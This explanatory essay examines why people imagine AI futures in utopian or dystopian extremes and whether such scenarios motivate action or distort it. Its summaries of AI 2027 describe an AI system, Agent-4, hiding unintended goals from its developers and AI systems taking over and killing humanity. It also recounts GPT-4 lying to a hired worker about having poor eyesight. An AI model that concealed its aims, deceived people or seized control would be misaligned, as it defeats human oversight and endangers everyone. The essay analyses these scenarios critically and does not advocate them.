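# Utopia and dystopia scenarios in thinking about AI: why people use them, and whether they motivate or distort action

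## What utopia and dystopia scenarios are, and how they are used for AI

Utopia and dystopia scenarios are stories about a future far better or far worse than the present. People who write about artificial intelligence (AI) often use them to explain why the technology matters.

*AI 2040* (2026) is a recent hopeful scenario from the AI Futures Project, a small non-profit that forecasts the future of AI. It begins in the late 2020s, when the United States and China agree to inspect each other's data centres and to hold back the most powerful AI until 2040. In the meantime, AI systems about as able as the most gifted humans become capable of most office work. Various diseases are cured, and each citizen receives a yearly dividend that grows from $25,000 in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, when having a job becomes more or less optional. The figures come from *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a summary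 by Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote parts of *AI 2040*.

The same group, the AI Futures Project, had published a catastrophe scenario, *AI 2027*, in April 2025. In it, a fictional American company called OpenBrain hands more and more of its research to its own AI systems, with a Chinese rival close behind. The newest system, Agent-4, develops aims its makers never intended and conceals them. Researchers catch it, someone leaks their memo to a newspaper, and a committee of executives and officials has to decide whether to stop. In one of the two endings, the work continues, and the AI systems take over the world's decisions and wipe out the human race, according to the summary in eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026).

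The group asks readers to treat *AI 2027* as its best guess about what would happen and *AI 2040* as its advice. The difference is easy to miss because the two texts look so alike.

### Utopia, dystopia, existential risk and scenario

Thomas More coined the word "utopia" in 1516 as the name of an imaginary island in a Latin book that is partly political philosophy and partly satire. The word comes from the Greek for "no place" and puns on the Greek for "good place".

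A utopia is an imagined society much better than the present one, whether or not anyone expects it. Some writers use a stricter definition. In *Utopia and Ideology in Cultural Dynamics*, the psychologists Kashima and Fernando describe an ideal or even perfect world. Stories about AI seldom go that far. In *AI 2040*, for example, the two great powers still distrust each other, and the plan has to account for computer chips that one of them has hidden. The writer Kevin Kelly's "protopia", a world that gets a little better each year, is too modest to count as a utopia, and The Week's *Future of generative AI* offers it as a middle course.

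A dystopia is an imagined future much worse than the present. Human extinction counts as one, although some authors reasonably treat it separately, since dystopias such as Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* still have people living in them. People also disagree about which futures are utopian and which are dystopian. In *Deep Utopia*, according to The Week, the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers a future in which AI does even parenting better than people do. The Economist remarked that this may sound more dystopian than utopian, but Bostrom argues otherwise.

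An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future potential. The second part of that definition matters for AI. Alexander says both of the group's stories begin on a course that leads either to the end of the world or to a permanent technological oligarchy, which people would survive. Many dystopias are not existential. Mass unemployment, for example, would be very bad, but a later government could still do something about it.

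A scenario describes a sequence of events leading to a possible future, which its author may or may not be forecasting. The British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) is an example that makes no forecast. Officials combined six uncertainties, including how fast AI will improve, whether it will stay controllable and how many jobs it will replace, into five futures. In the mildest, "Slow Burn", progress slows and AI causes less disruption than people expected. In the most extreme, "Take-Off", AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and "misaligned" systems, which do not act as their makers intended, pose severe risks. The officials assigned no likelihoods to these futures and expect the real one to mix elements of all five. They also left out any action by the British government, so that departments could test their own policies against each future.

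To choose the futures for the first version, in 2023, they took five uncertainties and gave each two extreme outcomes, which makes 32 combinations. They removed the incoherent ones, kept 13, and had experts vote for the five most diverse and informative. Because the experts were choosing for diversity, the number of bad scenarios in the set doesn't show how likely a bad outcome is. The AI Futures Project instead wrote its scenario one period at a time, asking what would come next, until it reached an ending. It then discarded that draft and did it all again. The text also drew on about 25 role-playing exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

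Picturing a future is also different from thinking it likely. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. An estimate like this doesn't require a scenario. The British officials described scenarios without saying how likely they were. Alexander's complaint is only about what people can imagine, since he thinks they cannot even visualise what AI going well would look like.

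### Four uses of a scenario

An author can describe a future to forecast it, warn against it, propose it as a goal, or convey how much is at stake. The same events could appear in all four kinds of text, but the author would make a different claim about them in each, so what counts as a good objection would also differ.

A forecaster claims that events will probably go roughly as described, and the claim can later be checked against what happened. *AI 2027* is a forecast by its makers' account: "Our goal is predictive accuracy." The AI Futures Project backed this up on its *About Us* page by offering $100 to anyone who found an error, at least $250 to anyone who changed its mind on an important forecast, and $2,500 for a high-quality rival scenario.

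*AI 2027* is a weaker forecast than its title suggests. The group thought 2027 was the single most likely year for artificial general intelligence (AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can) to arrive, but its members' medians, the dates by which they gave even odds, were somewhat later. In *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander told readers to think of it as an "80th percentile fast scenario", so most of the futures he considered possible would unfold more slowly. The group also regards April 2027 as the last point in the story that feels anywhere close to a robust prediction, and the extinction that journalists put in their summaries comes well after that.

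A warning can rest on a much lower probability than a prediction. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at a little over 10% still thinks survival is more likely, so they aren't predicting extinction, but a one-in-ten chance of everyone dying is plainly worth a warning. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he said that it and its competitor OpenAI were "gambling with our lives", which describes a risk rather than a certain disaster. Heeding a warning may also prevent the disaster, and then nobody can tell from the outcome alone whether the danger was real.

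The third use is to set a goal. The AI Futures Project calls *AI 2040* "a recommendation, not a prediction" and thinks it plausible enough to aim for. *AI 2040* includes one piece of wishful thinking, that the United States makes only good decisions, and has everyone else behave believably. The goal therefore relies on forecasts, such as that China would sign and that inspectors could find 98.5% of the existing AI chips. A critic can dispute either forecast while agreeing that the goal is attractive. One reader raised a similar objection in a comment on the group's announcement, doubting that a government which believed in superintelligence (AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task) would leave it in the hands of private companies. Alexander reports that the plan is also meant, more modestly, as a minimum standard, so that voters can ask whether a politician's AI proposal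 leads to anything as good.

Finally, an author may only want to show how much could be won or lost. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei (2024), Anthropic's chief executive, sketched a world in which everything goes right. He called the details guesses, and wrote that most people underestimate both how good and how bad AI could be. In *Three Observations* (2025), Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote more briefly that it is now possible to imagine a world that cures all diseases and leaves people more time with their families. Statements like these are about how much better the best outcome would be than the others. Anyone deciding how much effort AI deserves needs to know this, but also needs to know how likely the best outcome is and what the effort would change, which a description of it doesn't show.

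### One story read four ways

*AI 2027* shows how loosely a text is tied to its author's purpose.

Some people read *AI 2027* as a forecast, as its makers asked. Semafor called it a gloomy prediction of what will happen if AI progress continues unchecked, which is a conditional forecast. A reviewer at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organisation long concerned with the dangers of superintelligence, went further. In *Thoughts on AI 2027*, he wrote that the "race" ending, in which the company carries on, was the only realistic path, and that the "slowdown" ending was full of "wildly optimistic miracles". The group's method supports his view to some extent. They reached the race ending by following events wherever they seemed to lead, and added the slowdown ending because they wanted to depict a more hopeful outcome.

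*AI 2027* can also be read as a warning. Researchers suspect, on circumstantial evidence, that a system is working against them, but the people in charge keep going, with a competitor two months behind. A reader can take that as a mistake to avoid without believing that it will happen in 2027. This reading is consistent with a footnote, quoted by the commenter S.K. in *se gyges response to ai 2027*, which expresses the hope that the events depicted do not happen.

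Reading the scenario as a goal takes more effort, but readers could do so in two ways. One may treat the slowdown ending as a plan. Another, perhaps in a government ministry or at an AI company, may conclude that the future belongs to whoever builds superintelligence first, and decide to hurry. The text states that the scenario is "not a recommendation or exhortation", and the footnote denies any attempt at a self-fulfilling prophecy. These disclaimers make the intent clear, but they can't determine how readers use the story.

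Someone who finds the dates absurd and Agent-4 far-fetched may still come away thinking that a decision by a dozen people in a meeting room could one day matter to everyone alive. This reading of the text, as a statement of the stakes, survives even if almost every detail is wrong, which also makes it rather hard to argue with.

### What a utopia does to its audience

In *The Concept of Utopia* (1990), the sociologist Ruth Levitas distinguished three functions a utopia can have for its audience, and psychologists later took up her account. It can prompt change, when people treat the imagined society as a goal and work towards it. It can prompt criticism, when they compare it with their own society and notice what is wrong. Or it can compensate, when they enjoy it as an escape from their troubles. For example, if three people read that AI will cure most diseases, one might campaign for public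 money for medical AI, another might ask why so many patients still go without existing treatments, and the third might find the thought comforting and carry on as before.

Levitas connected criticism with desire for a better society, and change with hope, which requires believing that such a society is possible. Moylan (1992), reviewing her book in *Utopian Studies*, concluded that desire and criticism without hope easily turn into compensation. This is a concern for AI scenarios too. In *AI 2040*, two governments and a handful of companies make nearly all the important decisions, so ordinary readers may like the ending very much but see no part in it for themselves.

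A vision of a better future can also protect the present order. Kashima and Fernando cite the sociologist Karl Mannheim, who distinguished utopias, which people use to challenge the existing society, from ideologies, which help preserve it. A utopia can become an ideology. Their example is free-market economics, which was far from the dominant view when its advocates promoted it in the 1950s and 1960s but may now count as a defence of the status quo. When the head of an AI company talks about curing diseases, some listeners may take it as a reason to demand a different society, and others as a reason to let the company carry on.

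Dystopias have a similar range of uses. Kashima and Fernando treat a dystopia as a condition that people fear and try to avoid, so it can serve as a warning. It can also criticize the present. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's executives keep a suspect system running to stay ahead, which is a comment on how AI companies compete now. Or a dystopia can merely entertain, as *The Terminator* did for most of its viewers. Alexander rewrote *AI 2027* to make it engaging, and people can read it simply as a thriller.

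### Motivation, distortion and three positions

A story affects people's motivation if it raises or lowers the effort they make. Effort can mean time, money, a vote or a change of career, or, for a company or government, a safety budget or a law. Stated intentions are weaker evidence than any of these. A story distorts if it leaves people with a false belief or sends their effort in the wrong direction.

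A scenario can both motivate a person and distort her beliefs or misdirect her effort, but evidence of one effect is not evidence of the others. For example, a student might read *AI 2027* and be motivated to give up her degree to work on AI safety at once. If she did so because she was sure that general AI would arrive in 2027, the story also distorted her beliefs, since its authors were not sure. If two more years of study would have made her far more useful, it also misdirected her effort.

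Distortion is harder to establish than motivation, because it requires a standard of accuracy. Researchers can compare people's fear of a familiar disease with how often the disease occurs. Nobody has such a figure for extinction by AI, so neither great fear nor great calm proves that someone is wrong. Researchers can still identify beliefs that contradict themselves or that credit an author with a claim the author never made.

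People disagree about what to do with these stories. Some warn of catastrophe, as Hubinger and Coxon did in September 2026, so that people take the worst outcome seriously enough to prevent it. Others want to inspire people with a good future. Cave (2026) argues in *Principles for a New Utopianism*, an essay for Google DeepMind's institute, that averting apocalypse is not enough and that people need visions of utopia too. A third group wants people to stop reasoning from the extremes. Lennard (2026) argues for this in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, because a choice between apocalypse and redemption draws attention away from the data centres and AI weapons that already exist.

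## Why people picture AI's future in extremes

Whichever of these positions is right, people often talk about AI in extremes, possibly for reasons that have little to do with AI. They have seen many films about killer robots, and catastrophes make good stories. They may also think about the distant future in starker terms than they do about next week, and many are already gloomy about their society. The evidence for these explanations varies considerably in quality, and much of it comes from research on other subjects.

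### Films and the imagination gap

The most direct evidence comes from *Envisioning AI futures* (Vicsek and Pinter, 2026), which reports interviews with 60 undergraduates in Budapest, aged 19 to 23. Thirty interviews took place between October 2021 and April 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and 30 between October 2024 and February 2025. The study excluded students of science, technology, engineering and mathematics, and anyone with a job in IT. Only 15 of the 60 said they liked science fiction.

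The interviewers asked each student to imagine a bad and a good long-term future involving AI and robots, regardless of how likely either was. In a separate part of the interview, they asked what the student expected to happen. The researchers could then tell students who described a robot war because they could picture one from students who thought one was coming.

Students readily described bad futures, including machine uprisings, robot dictatorships, and people with nothing useful left to do, as in *WALL-E*. About a third of the sample, including one student who answered "Like the Matrix!", used a film as shorthand for a scenario they assumed the interviewer already knew.

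The students' descriptions of good futures were mostly short and vague. One student said that healthcare and education would be much better and every country safer. Others imagined robots washing the dishes, or a house that obeys spoken commands. "Ease" was by far the most common theme. The interviews contained only a few references to hopeful science fiction: *Star Wars*, *Her* and *Elysium*, though most people in *Elysium* live on a ruined Earth. Some students described a detailed utopia, drawing on games, news about current AI, or the idyllic early scenes of a film before the trouble starts.

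Vicsek and Pinter say people can picture and elaborate a dystopian future much more easily than a utopian one. They call this difference the "AI futures imagination gap" and attribute it to the dystopian stories in circulation. Their interviews support Alexander's complaint that people cannot visualise AI going well.

The interviews also qualify the idea that people think in extremes, because the students imagined extreme futures mainly when those futures were bad. Their dystopias involved the collapse of civilisation, while their utopias were roughly the present day with better appliances, even though the interviewers had asked about the long term. At least one interviewer asked for a "very negative future", which would push the answers towards the extreme. Amodei and Altman, who imagine AI curing most or all diseases, seem unusual in having an ambitious utopia.

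The students typically thought science fiction contains some truth but exaggerates it enormously. Six called it entirely unrealistic, and two called it highly realistic. Most thought the films' dystopias were unlikely and 100 to 200 years away, and considered a mildly good future with helpful robots more achievable. A few disliked the films' gloom so much that they became more positive about AI, which the researchers call a boomerang effect.

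Yet the students still drew on films when they thought about AI. Fifty of the 60 mentioned science fiction without prompting. Seven of the eight who said it had not influenced them brought it up anyway. One student said *The Terminator* had influenced him although he had never seen it, presumably through jokes and conversation. Vicsek and Pinter point out that people who hear warnings about AI may dismiss a real danger because it sounds like a film.

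Students in the second wave relied less on films and more on their own experience of AI systems. They talked more about misinformation, lost jobs and unfair automated decisions. In the first wave, students often assumed that AI would not produce real art for the foreseeable future, but that assumption had largely disappeared by the second wave. Many students still found AI's future hard to imagine, even after using it.

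The sample is small and unrepresentative, as the researchers acknowledge. Young, educated city-dwellers have probably encountered more dystopian fiction than their grandparents, and they may also be less afraid of AI. The two waves had different participants, so ChatGPT may not explain every difference between them. The cause of the gap is also hard to identify, because all the students had grown up with Hollywood's stories, directly or indirectly, and the researchers had no comparison group that hadn't. People might find disasters easier to imagine even without these films, and make films about disasters for that reason.

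### Why catastrophe makes the better story

One of the students explained the shortage of happy films by saying that a dystopia has "more potential for drama or story". This seems right, because a plot needs something to go wrong. *AI 2027* has a machine with hidden aims, a leaked memo and a competitor close behind, whereas a society that has already solved its main problems gives a writer much less to work with.

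In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) described a "good-story bias" in how people judge the future. He argued that if films, television and novels shape people's sense of which futures are realistic, people should suspect themselves of overestimating the probability of futures that make good stories, simply because those are familiar. His example was humanity suddenly going extinct, with no warning and no successor. This may be much more probable than human heroes driving off an army of robots, but it wouldn't be much fun to watch, so few films show it and it seems far-fetched.

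Bostrom thought that correcting for this bias might raise the total estimated probability of an existential disaster rather than lower it. The correction takes probability away from dramatic disasters and gives it to dull ones, so a war against robots should seem less likely than it does, and an extinction without any fighting more likely. He had no experiment to show that the bias exists, however. He offered it as a supposition and described the research on how people estimate risks as ambiguous.

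People can also turn true events into better stories as they retell them. Amanda Gefter's essay *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) gives an example. The historian Yuval Noah Harari told television audiences that GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023, couldn't solve a visual puzzle meant to keep robots off websites, so it went online to hire a human to solve it. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have poor eyesight. Harari's version has an obstacle, a suspicious stranger and a successful lie, and one audience gasped. Gefter calls it "wildly misleading" and refers to the transcripts of the experiment. She objects to how Harari told the story; whether AI systems deceive people is a separate question.

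Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), a co-founder of MIRI, argued in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* that using fiction as a starting point leads to mistakes even if nobody believes the stories. He wrote that when he tried to introduce people to advanced AI, more than half the time they first mentioned *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots.

Yudkowsky's main reason is that stories contain no probabilities. A novelist has to choose what happens, even where a forecaster could say "I don't know". Yudkowsky wrote a parody in which the hero carries a titanium sword with 30% probability, a crowbar with 20% and a black discus with 45%, with the other 5% spread over outcomes too minor to list. The result is unreadable, which is why real novelists choose one line of events and fill it with details that nobody has evidence for.

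A film also gets people to consider a very specific possibility before they have any reason to single it out. Yudkowsky called the future in *The Matrix*, where machines keep humans in capsules, a "100-bit proposition". One bit of evidence halves the number of equally likely possibilities, so it takes 100 bits to pick out one from 2<sup>100</sup> (about a million million million million million). After 98 bits, only four would remain, and it would make sense to ask whether the capsules are the right one. The numbers are only illustrative, but his point is that nearly all the evidence is needed to narrow the enormous range of possibilities to the last few, and someone who begins with "Will it be like *The Matrix*?" has skipped that step.

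The choice of film affects which questions people ask. *The Matrix* brings to mind a long struggle between two armies, so people ask who would win, not what kinds of AI someone could build or whether there would be a struggle at all if one side were far more intelligent. Yudkowsky thought people treat a film much like a historical precedent, asking "But didn't that lead to nuclear war in *The Terminator*?" in the tone they might use about a real war in another country. In his words, "The movie is not believed, but it is available." He had caught himself doing the same when he defended a character in a Vernor Vinge novel as if the man had existed.

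Yudkowsky relied on his own conversations, but the Budapest interviews support him on this point, since most students doubted the films and used them anyway. As a remedy, Yudkowsky wanted people to stop thinking with other people's fictions, which he said keep them from using their own imagination. Vicsek and Pinter instead want a greater variety of positive visions. Citizens could produce some of these through backcasting, which means describing a future they want and working backwards to the steps that would lead there.

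His objection also applies to serious scenarios such as *AI 2027*, which, like films, have to follow one line of events at a time. *AI 2027* has two endings, but this only partly solves the problem. Other possibilities have to be explained outside the story, as when Alexander told readers that most of the futures he considered possible were slower.

### How people think about distant things

Films and plots explain why dystopias are vivid, but not why people picture extremely good futures. Construal level theory, developed by the psychologists Nira Liberman and Yaacov Trope, could in principle explain both. According to the theory, people think more abstractly about things that seem further away in time or space, more socially distant, or less likely to happen. For example, a year before a friend's wedding, you think about love and well-dressed guests, but the day before, you think about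 what to wear and how to get there from the hotel.

An abstract picture leaves out details that don't fit. A good day tomorrow probably includes a dull meeting, but a good day next year may consist entirely of good things. Liberman, Sagristano and Trope (2002), in *The effect of temporal distance on level of mental construal*, tested this with students at Columbia University. Each student imagined having either a good or a bad day, either tomorrow or a year later, listed what would happen, and rated each event from −3 (very negative) to 3 (very positive). The researchers analysed the answers of 141 students:

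| | Tomorrow | A year from now |
|---|---|---|
| Good day | 2.25 | 2.49 |
| Bad day | −1.81 | −1.98 |

The distant good day was better and the distant bad day worse, and the events within a distant day were more alike, though these differences were small on a seven-point scale. The researchers noted that students asked about next year might have thought of the best or worst day of the year, which would be more extreme than tomorrow. To address this, they gave everyone in a further study the same list of everyday tasks. Students' predictions of how well they would cope varied less from task to task for a distant week than for the next one. That supports the idea that people simplify the distant future, but it doesn't show that they make it more extreme.

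In *The Future Seems Shiny*, the economist Robin Hanson applied the theory to the far future. He argued that people picture it as containing a few distinct groups, such as humans and robots, and pay little attention to disagreements within each. They also think about distant matters in terms of ideals, with less regard for practical constraints and messy desires, and explain good acts by virtue and bad ones by vice. In his account, this makes it easy to imagine humans and robots as two united groups, each committed to its principles, going to war with each other.

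In *Abstract/Distant Future Bias* (2008), Hanson wrote that this way of thinking leaves out trillions of quirky future creatures, mostly getting along and enjoying their ordinary days, in cultures too varied to predict. He also thought people would be too confident about the distant future. Nussbaum, Liberman and Trope reported some evidence for this in *Predicting the Near and Distant Future* (2006). Their participants were more confident in theory-based predictions of a psychology experiment's results when the experiment was further in the future.

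Hanson has also used the theory to explain why utopias are hard to describe. In *Why We Don't Know What We Want* (2022), he argues that people hold their most general values in an abstract form, which makes them hard to compare. Someone may value both freedom and security without knowing how much of one she would give up for the other, but a concrete utopia has to settle that trade-off. If Hanson is right, more hopeful films would only partly close the imagination gap, because viewers would still be unsure which of the worlds they wanted.

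The theory behind this has done badly in recent tests. *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2025) reports data from 11,775 people in 27 countries and regions. In the part about time, 2,941 participants chose between concrete and abstract descriptions of actions. Locking a door, for example, could be "putting a key in the lock" or "securing the house". In the original experiment, people thinking about next year chose the abstract descriptions more often than people thinking about tomorrow, by 0.92 standard deviations. In the new one, the difference was 0.08. The effects of distance in space and of unlikelihood were even smaller, and the researchers could not distinguish them from zero.

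*Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025), a conference abstract, reports a similar result for the wider literature. The researchers repeated 20 randomly sampled published studies with a total of 6,513 participants, and 19 of the studies failed to replicate.

Defenders of the theory replied in *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*. They blamed inattentive participants, poor translations, people answering in a non-native language, and weak or confusing ways of suggesting distance. They also reported a reanalysis and a new experiment, both showing an effect of time. Calderon and colleagues had already checked part of this criticism by leaving out the roughly one-fifth of participants in the time experiment who failed a comprehension check, which did not change the estimate of 0.08. An effect of time may well exist, but it is probably much smaller than the early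 experiments suggested.

Hanson's explanation therefore deserves little weight, even if his description of how people imagine the future sounds familiar. Calderon and colleagues did not repeat the study of good and bad days, but that study concerned one day in a student's life a year ahead, which is a very different subject from the fate of humanity in a century. The Budapest students are also a problem for the theory, because they were thinking about the long term and their good futures still consisted largely of housework.

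### Pessimism about the group

People may also bring a general gloom about public affairs to their thinking about AI. Psychologists call imagining the future of a group, usually one's country, "collective future thinking." In *Staying positive in a dystopian future*, Shrikanth and colleagues (2018) found that people are positive about their own future but negative about their country's. The pattern extended into the distant future and also appeared in a Canadian sample. When asked about their country's future, people report more worries than things they are excited about, which researchers call the collective negativity bias. The word "bias" is slightly misleading, since a country may really have more to worry about than to look forward to.

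Peña and Rajaram (2026), in *Do emotional and social primers change the pessimism in collective future thinking?*, tried to shift Americans' pessimism about their country's future. In four experiments, people read examples of what others had imagined for the country before giving their own. The examples were neutral, positive or negative, and in some cases the researchers said they came from the participants' peers. People still listed more worries than hopes, and neither the tone of the examples nor their supposed source much changed the gap. The researchers found this striking, because people are free to imagine any future they like.

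In an experiment, reading a few positive examples didn't make people less pessimistic about AI, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes that a few cheerful stories will. Negative examples didn't deepen the pessimism either, which is a problem for the cultural explanation. But a few examples are a much weaker influence than twenty years of films, so the results don't rule out a slow effect of culture.

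How close people feel to a group may affect how pessimistic they are about its future. Shrikanth and colleagues found that the pattern depends on a person's relation to the group. Berntsen and Rubin (2024) examined this idea by asking 299 people to imagine the futures of their country and their family and rate how central each was to their identity. If closeness reduces pessimism, people should be quite pessimistic about humanity as a whole, the group at stake in most AI scenarios, because few feel as close to it as to their family. This is a guess, since these researchers asked about countries and families.

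Li and Szpunar (2020) reported in *Collective Future Thinking* that people come up with more worries about their country when they discuss its future with others. People who learn about AI from arguments on social media could likewise come up with more worries about it, although arguing with strangers online differs in many ways from a conversation in a psychology experiment.

Even if all this applies to AI, it would explain only why people lean negative, not why they picture extremes. Someone can worry about rents, hospitals and the next election without expecting a catastrophe. It also cannot explain why the heads of AI companies are so enthusiastic.

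### The stakes may really be extreme

These explanations would all apply to some extent whatever AI was like. A simpler explanation is that people describe extreme futures because AI could bring them about.

Someone can believe this and also believe that the biases exist. In the paper that describes good-story bias, Bostrom wrote that it would be misguided to put the chance of an existential disaster below 25%, and that even a chance of about 1% would deserve very serious attention because so much is at stake. The 25% figure covered every kind of existential risk, including nanotechnology and nuclear war. He based it mainly on the technologies themselves and only secondarily on arguments about psychology.

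In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future* (2023), Hanson wrote that most people are vaguely optimistic about the future until someone shows them a distant one in plausible detail, which makes them deeply uncomfortable. He thought systems like ChatGPT had given them such a view. He also argued that much of what they fear from AI, descendants with different values who become more powerful than they are, would happen through cultural change anyway. His evidence was four decades of watching audiences. One reader replied that he and his friends welcomed new technology in general but feared superhuman AI because it might wipe out humans, as humans have wiped out less intelligent species.

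If Hanson were right that a general fear of change explains why people like this reader are nervous about AI, we would expect them to be nervous about other new technologies too. Some are not, so fear of change doesn't explain their views well, though it might explain other people's.

People probably picture extremes for different reasons. The students in Budapest described robot wars that most of them thought unlikely, so a belief in extreme stakes can hardly explain those pictures. Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance of human extinction within a decade is a forecast, and pointing out that it resembles *The Terminator* would not refute it. Hanson himself accepts that a future people are biased to expect may still happen. Whether AI's outcomes will be extreme therefore depends on arguments about AI, and the people who have thought hardest about those arguments disagree.

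## The case for warning with catastrophe

Some people think it is right to warn of catastrophe long before experts agree. The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas gave the best-known argument for this in *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979 and in English in 1984. He was concerned with pollution and exhausted resources rather than AI. He considered these environmental dangers a greater threat than nuclear war because industrial societies could ruin the planet just by carrying on as usual, whereas someone has to decide to start a nuclear war.

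### Why Jonas wanted people to be afraid

Jonas called his method the "heuristics of fear", a heuristic being an aid to discovery. His reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Modern technology lets people do harm that reaches the whole planet and generations not yet born. Earlier moral philosophers assumed that human action had a short reach, as Jonas had argued in *Technology and Responsibility*, so their rules don't cover such harm.
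2. Knowing about a duty to future generations is not enough to make anyone act on it. People also need to feel something, and they feel little for strangers who don't exist yet.
3. People recognise what is bad more easily than what is good, and disagree about it less.
4. They should therefore make an effort to imagine the loss of what is at risk, which will show them what they value and make them care about it.
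5. If a technology might destroy humanity or might bring great benefits, and nobody can tell which, they should act on the bad forecast.

Jonas wrote that moral philosophy "must consult our fears prior to our wishes". His idea was that people learn what they value by imagining its loss. Suppose someone reads a story in which AI systems run everything well and nobody is poor, but people no longer decide anything important. If she finds this horrible, she has learned that she values having a say, which she may have taken for granted.

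Jonas also considered it a duty to seek out this fear, which is puzzling because people can't feel afraid at will. Ferguson (2025), in *Toward a “strong” normativity of fear in Hans Jonas and Aristotle*, compares Jonas's demand with Greta Thunberg's 2019 speech at Davos, in which she told adults she wanted them to panic. Ferguson interprets such demands as calls to try to imagine disaster, which people can do at will, in the hope that their feelings will change. The Budapest students pictured AI disasters easily but mostly thought them unlikely, so picturing a disaster may not be enough to make people fear it.

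The rule about acting on the bad forecast needs a separate argument, because imagining a loss shows how much it would matter, not how likely it is. Jonas knew this, and Ferguson quotes him as saying that what people fear most is not necessarily what most deserves fear, and that fear is a useful "first word" but not the last. His separate argument is that nobody may gamble the existence of humanity on making life better, because humanity can do without the greatest good but can't survive the greatest evil. He does allow people to bet their own property, and a statesman to risk many lives to avert something worse.

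Jonas's position is much stricter than weighing harms against benefits. Imagine a technology with a 1% chance of killing all 8 billion people and a 99% chance of curing every disease. The expected death toll is 80 million, about as many people as already die every 16 months. Someone who counted only people now alive might well accept that risk, but Jonas would refuse it however large the benefits were.

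### Dupuy's fated catastrophe

The French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy built on Jonas but thought that people can know about a danger and still not believe in it. In *Enlightened Doomsaying and the Concern for the Future*, he recalls Primo Levi's question of why many European Jews refused to believe in the extermination even on the platform at Auschwitz. Levi answered with an old German saying that what is morally impossible cannot exist. Dupuy considers this ability not to see the main obstacle for anyone who prophesies doom. More research doesn't remove it, and he complains that people cite precaution as a reason to do more research before they act.

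Dupuy blames the way people think about time. They picture the future as a tree with many branches, some of which avoid the catastrophe, so acting now never seems absolutely urgent. He proposes "enlightened doomsaying": people should treat the catastrophe as a fixed part of the future, put themselves in the time after it, and ask what could have prevented it. An official who reads that AI has a 10% chance of causing a disaster may file the report and go to lunch. If she had to draft the public inquiry into that disaster, she would have to write down who ignored which report. (The exercise is more of a strain with extinction, since nobody would be left to hold an inquiry.)

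If the catastrophe really is fixed, there is no point in trying to prevent it, and if people do prevent it, it was never fixed. A forecaster whose words affect what people do has to find a forecast that still comes true after they hear it. If she announces a catastrophe and people take her seriously, they prevent it and she was wrong. If she announces that all will be well, they may relax and bring the catastrophe about. Dupuy's solution is to treat the fate itself as slightly uncertain, so that the catastrophe is coming unless some accident intervenes. His model is nuclear deterrence, where he thinks leaders kept the peace because war always seemed close.

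It isn't clear that this works. Listeners who understand the method know that the doom is conditional, which returns them to the branching tree of possible futures, while those who don't understand it may simply give up. Castel argues that if people accepted that humanity was about to end, they would probably become more selfish, use up the remaining resources even faster and fight wars to postpone the end by a few years, all of which would help to bring it about.

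### Judging a warning that did not come true

Dupuy's example of a successful warning is the biblical story of Jonah, whom God sends to announce the destruction of Nineveh. Jonah runs away because, in Dupuy's reading, he foresees that the people will repent, God will spare them, and he will look like a false prophet. When he finally delivers the message, the people repent and God spares them.

Jonas had the same worry about his own contemporaries. *Technology, Philosophy, and Faith*, in the Claremont Review of Books, quotes him calling it "the height of injustice" to mock alarmists later because things hadn't turned out so badly. He was right that the absence of a disaster doesn't by itself discredit the warning, but it doesn't show the warning was justified either, and every alarmist could use the same defence.

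When a predicted catastrophe doesn't happen, one test of the warning is whether people acted on it. In 1987, governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, so it would be silly to mock the scientists because the layer is still there. The doomsayers described in Claremont Review of Books also expected overpopulation to help exhaust the earth's life-sustaining resources soon. The world has gained more than three billion people since Jonas's book came out in English, and it still feeds most of them, so people heeding the warning can't be the whole reason that prediction hasn't come true.

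People may also have been lucky. It is right to warn a friend not to play Russian roulette, even though the friend would survive five times out of six. Similarly, humanity will probably survive the next decade even if Hubinger's estimate of a little over 10% is correct. *Reasoning the Disaster* (Simmons, 2016) quotes Dupuy making a similar point, that it will always remain true that the catastrophe could have taken place.

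We can check a forecaster's whole record on smaller disasters. If she gives 50 unrelated warnings at 10% each, about five should come true, and the chance that none does is only about half a percent. This doesn't work for extinction, because nobody would be around to record that she was right, so every record of extinction warnings consists of failures. That is unfair to the people who warn, but it also makes them hard to correct. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), AI developers whose critics say their work will destroy the world, complain that such warnings are unfalsifiable. It is probably sensible to judge an extinction warning by the reasons for it and by the forecaster's more modest predictions, which other people can check.

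### Why Yudkowsky and Soares talk about extinction

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, wrote the best-known warning about AI, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They claim that if anyone builds superintelligence with methods remotely like the current ones, every human will die. They want governments to stop companies from trying to build it.

Many people who share some of Soares and Yudkowsky's fears prefer to talk about lost jobs, deepfakes or terrorists with chatbots, which sound less strange than extinction. Soares explains why he and Yudkowsky don't in *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, on the book's website. He argues that people are good at noticing when a speaker presents an argument he considers secondary, and that they trust him less afterwards. Measures against deepfakes would also do little to stop superintelligence, and there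 may be no time to introduce politicians to the subject gradually, starting with familiar problems.

In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares (2025) says he thinks plain talk is received better. He describes a dinner where he encouraged the guests to tell an elected official what they really thought. Their boldest warning was that AI might help Iran make nuclear material. The official replied that he was much more worried about superintelligence wiping everyone out, perhaps starting within three years.

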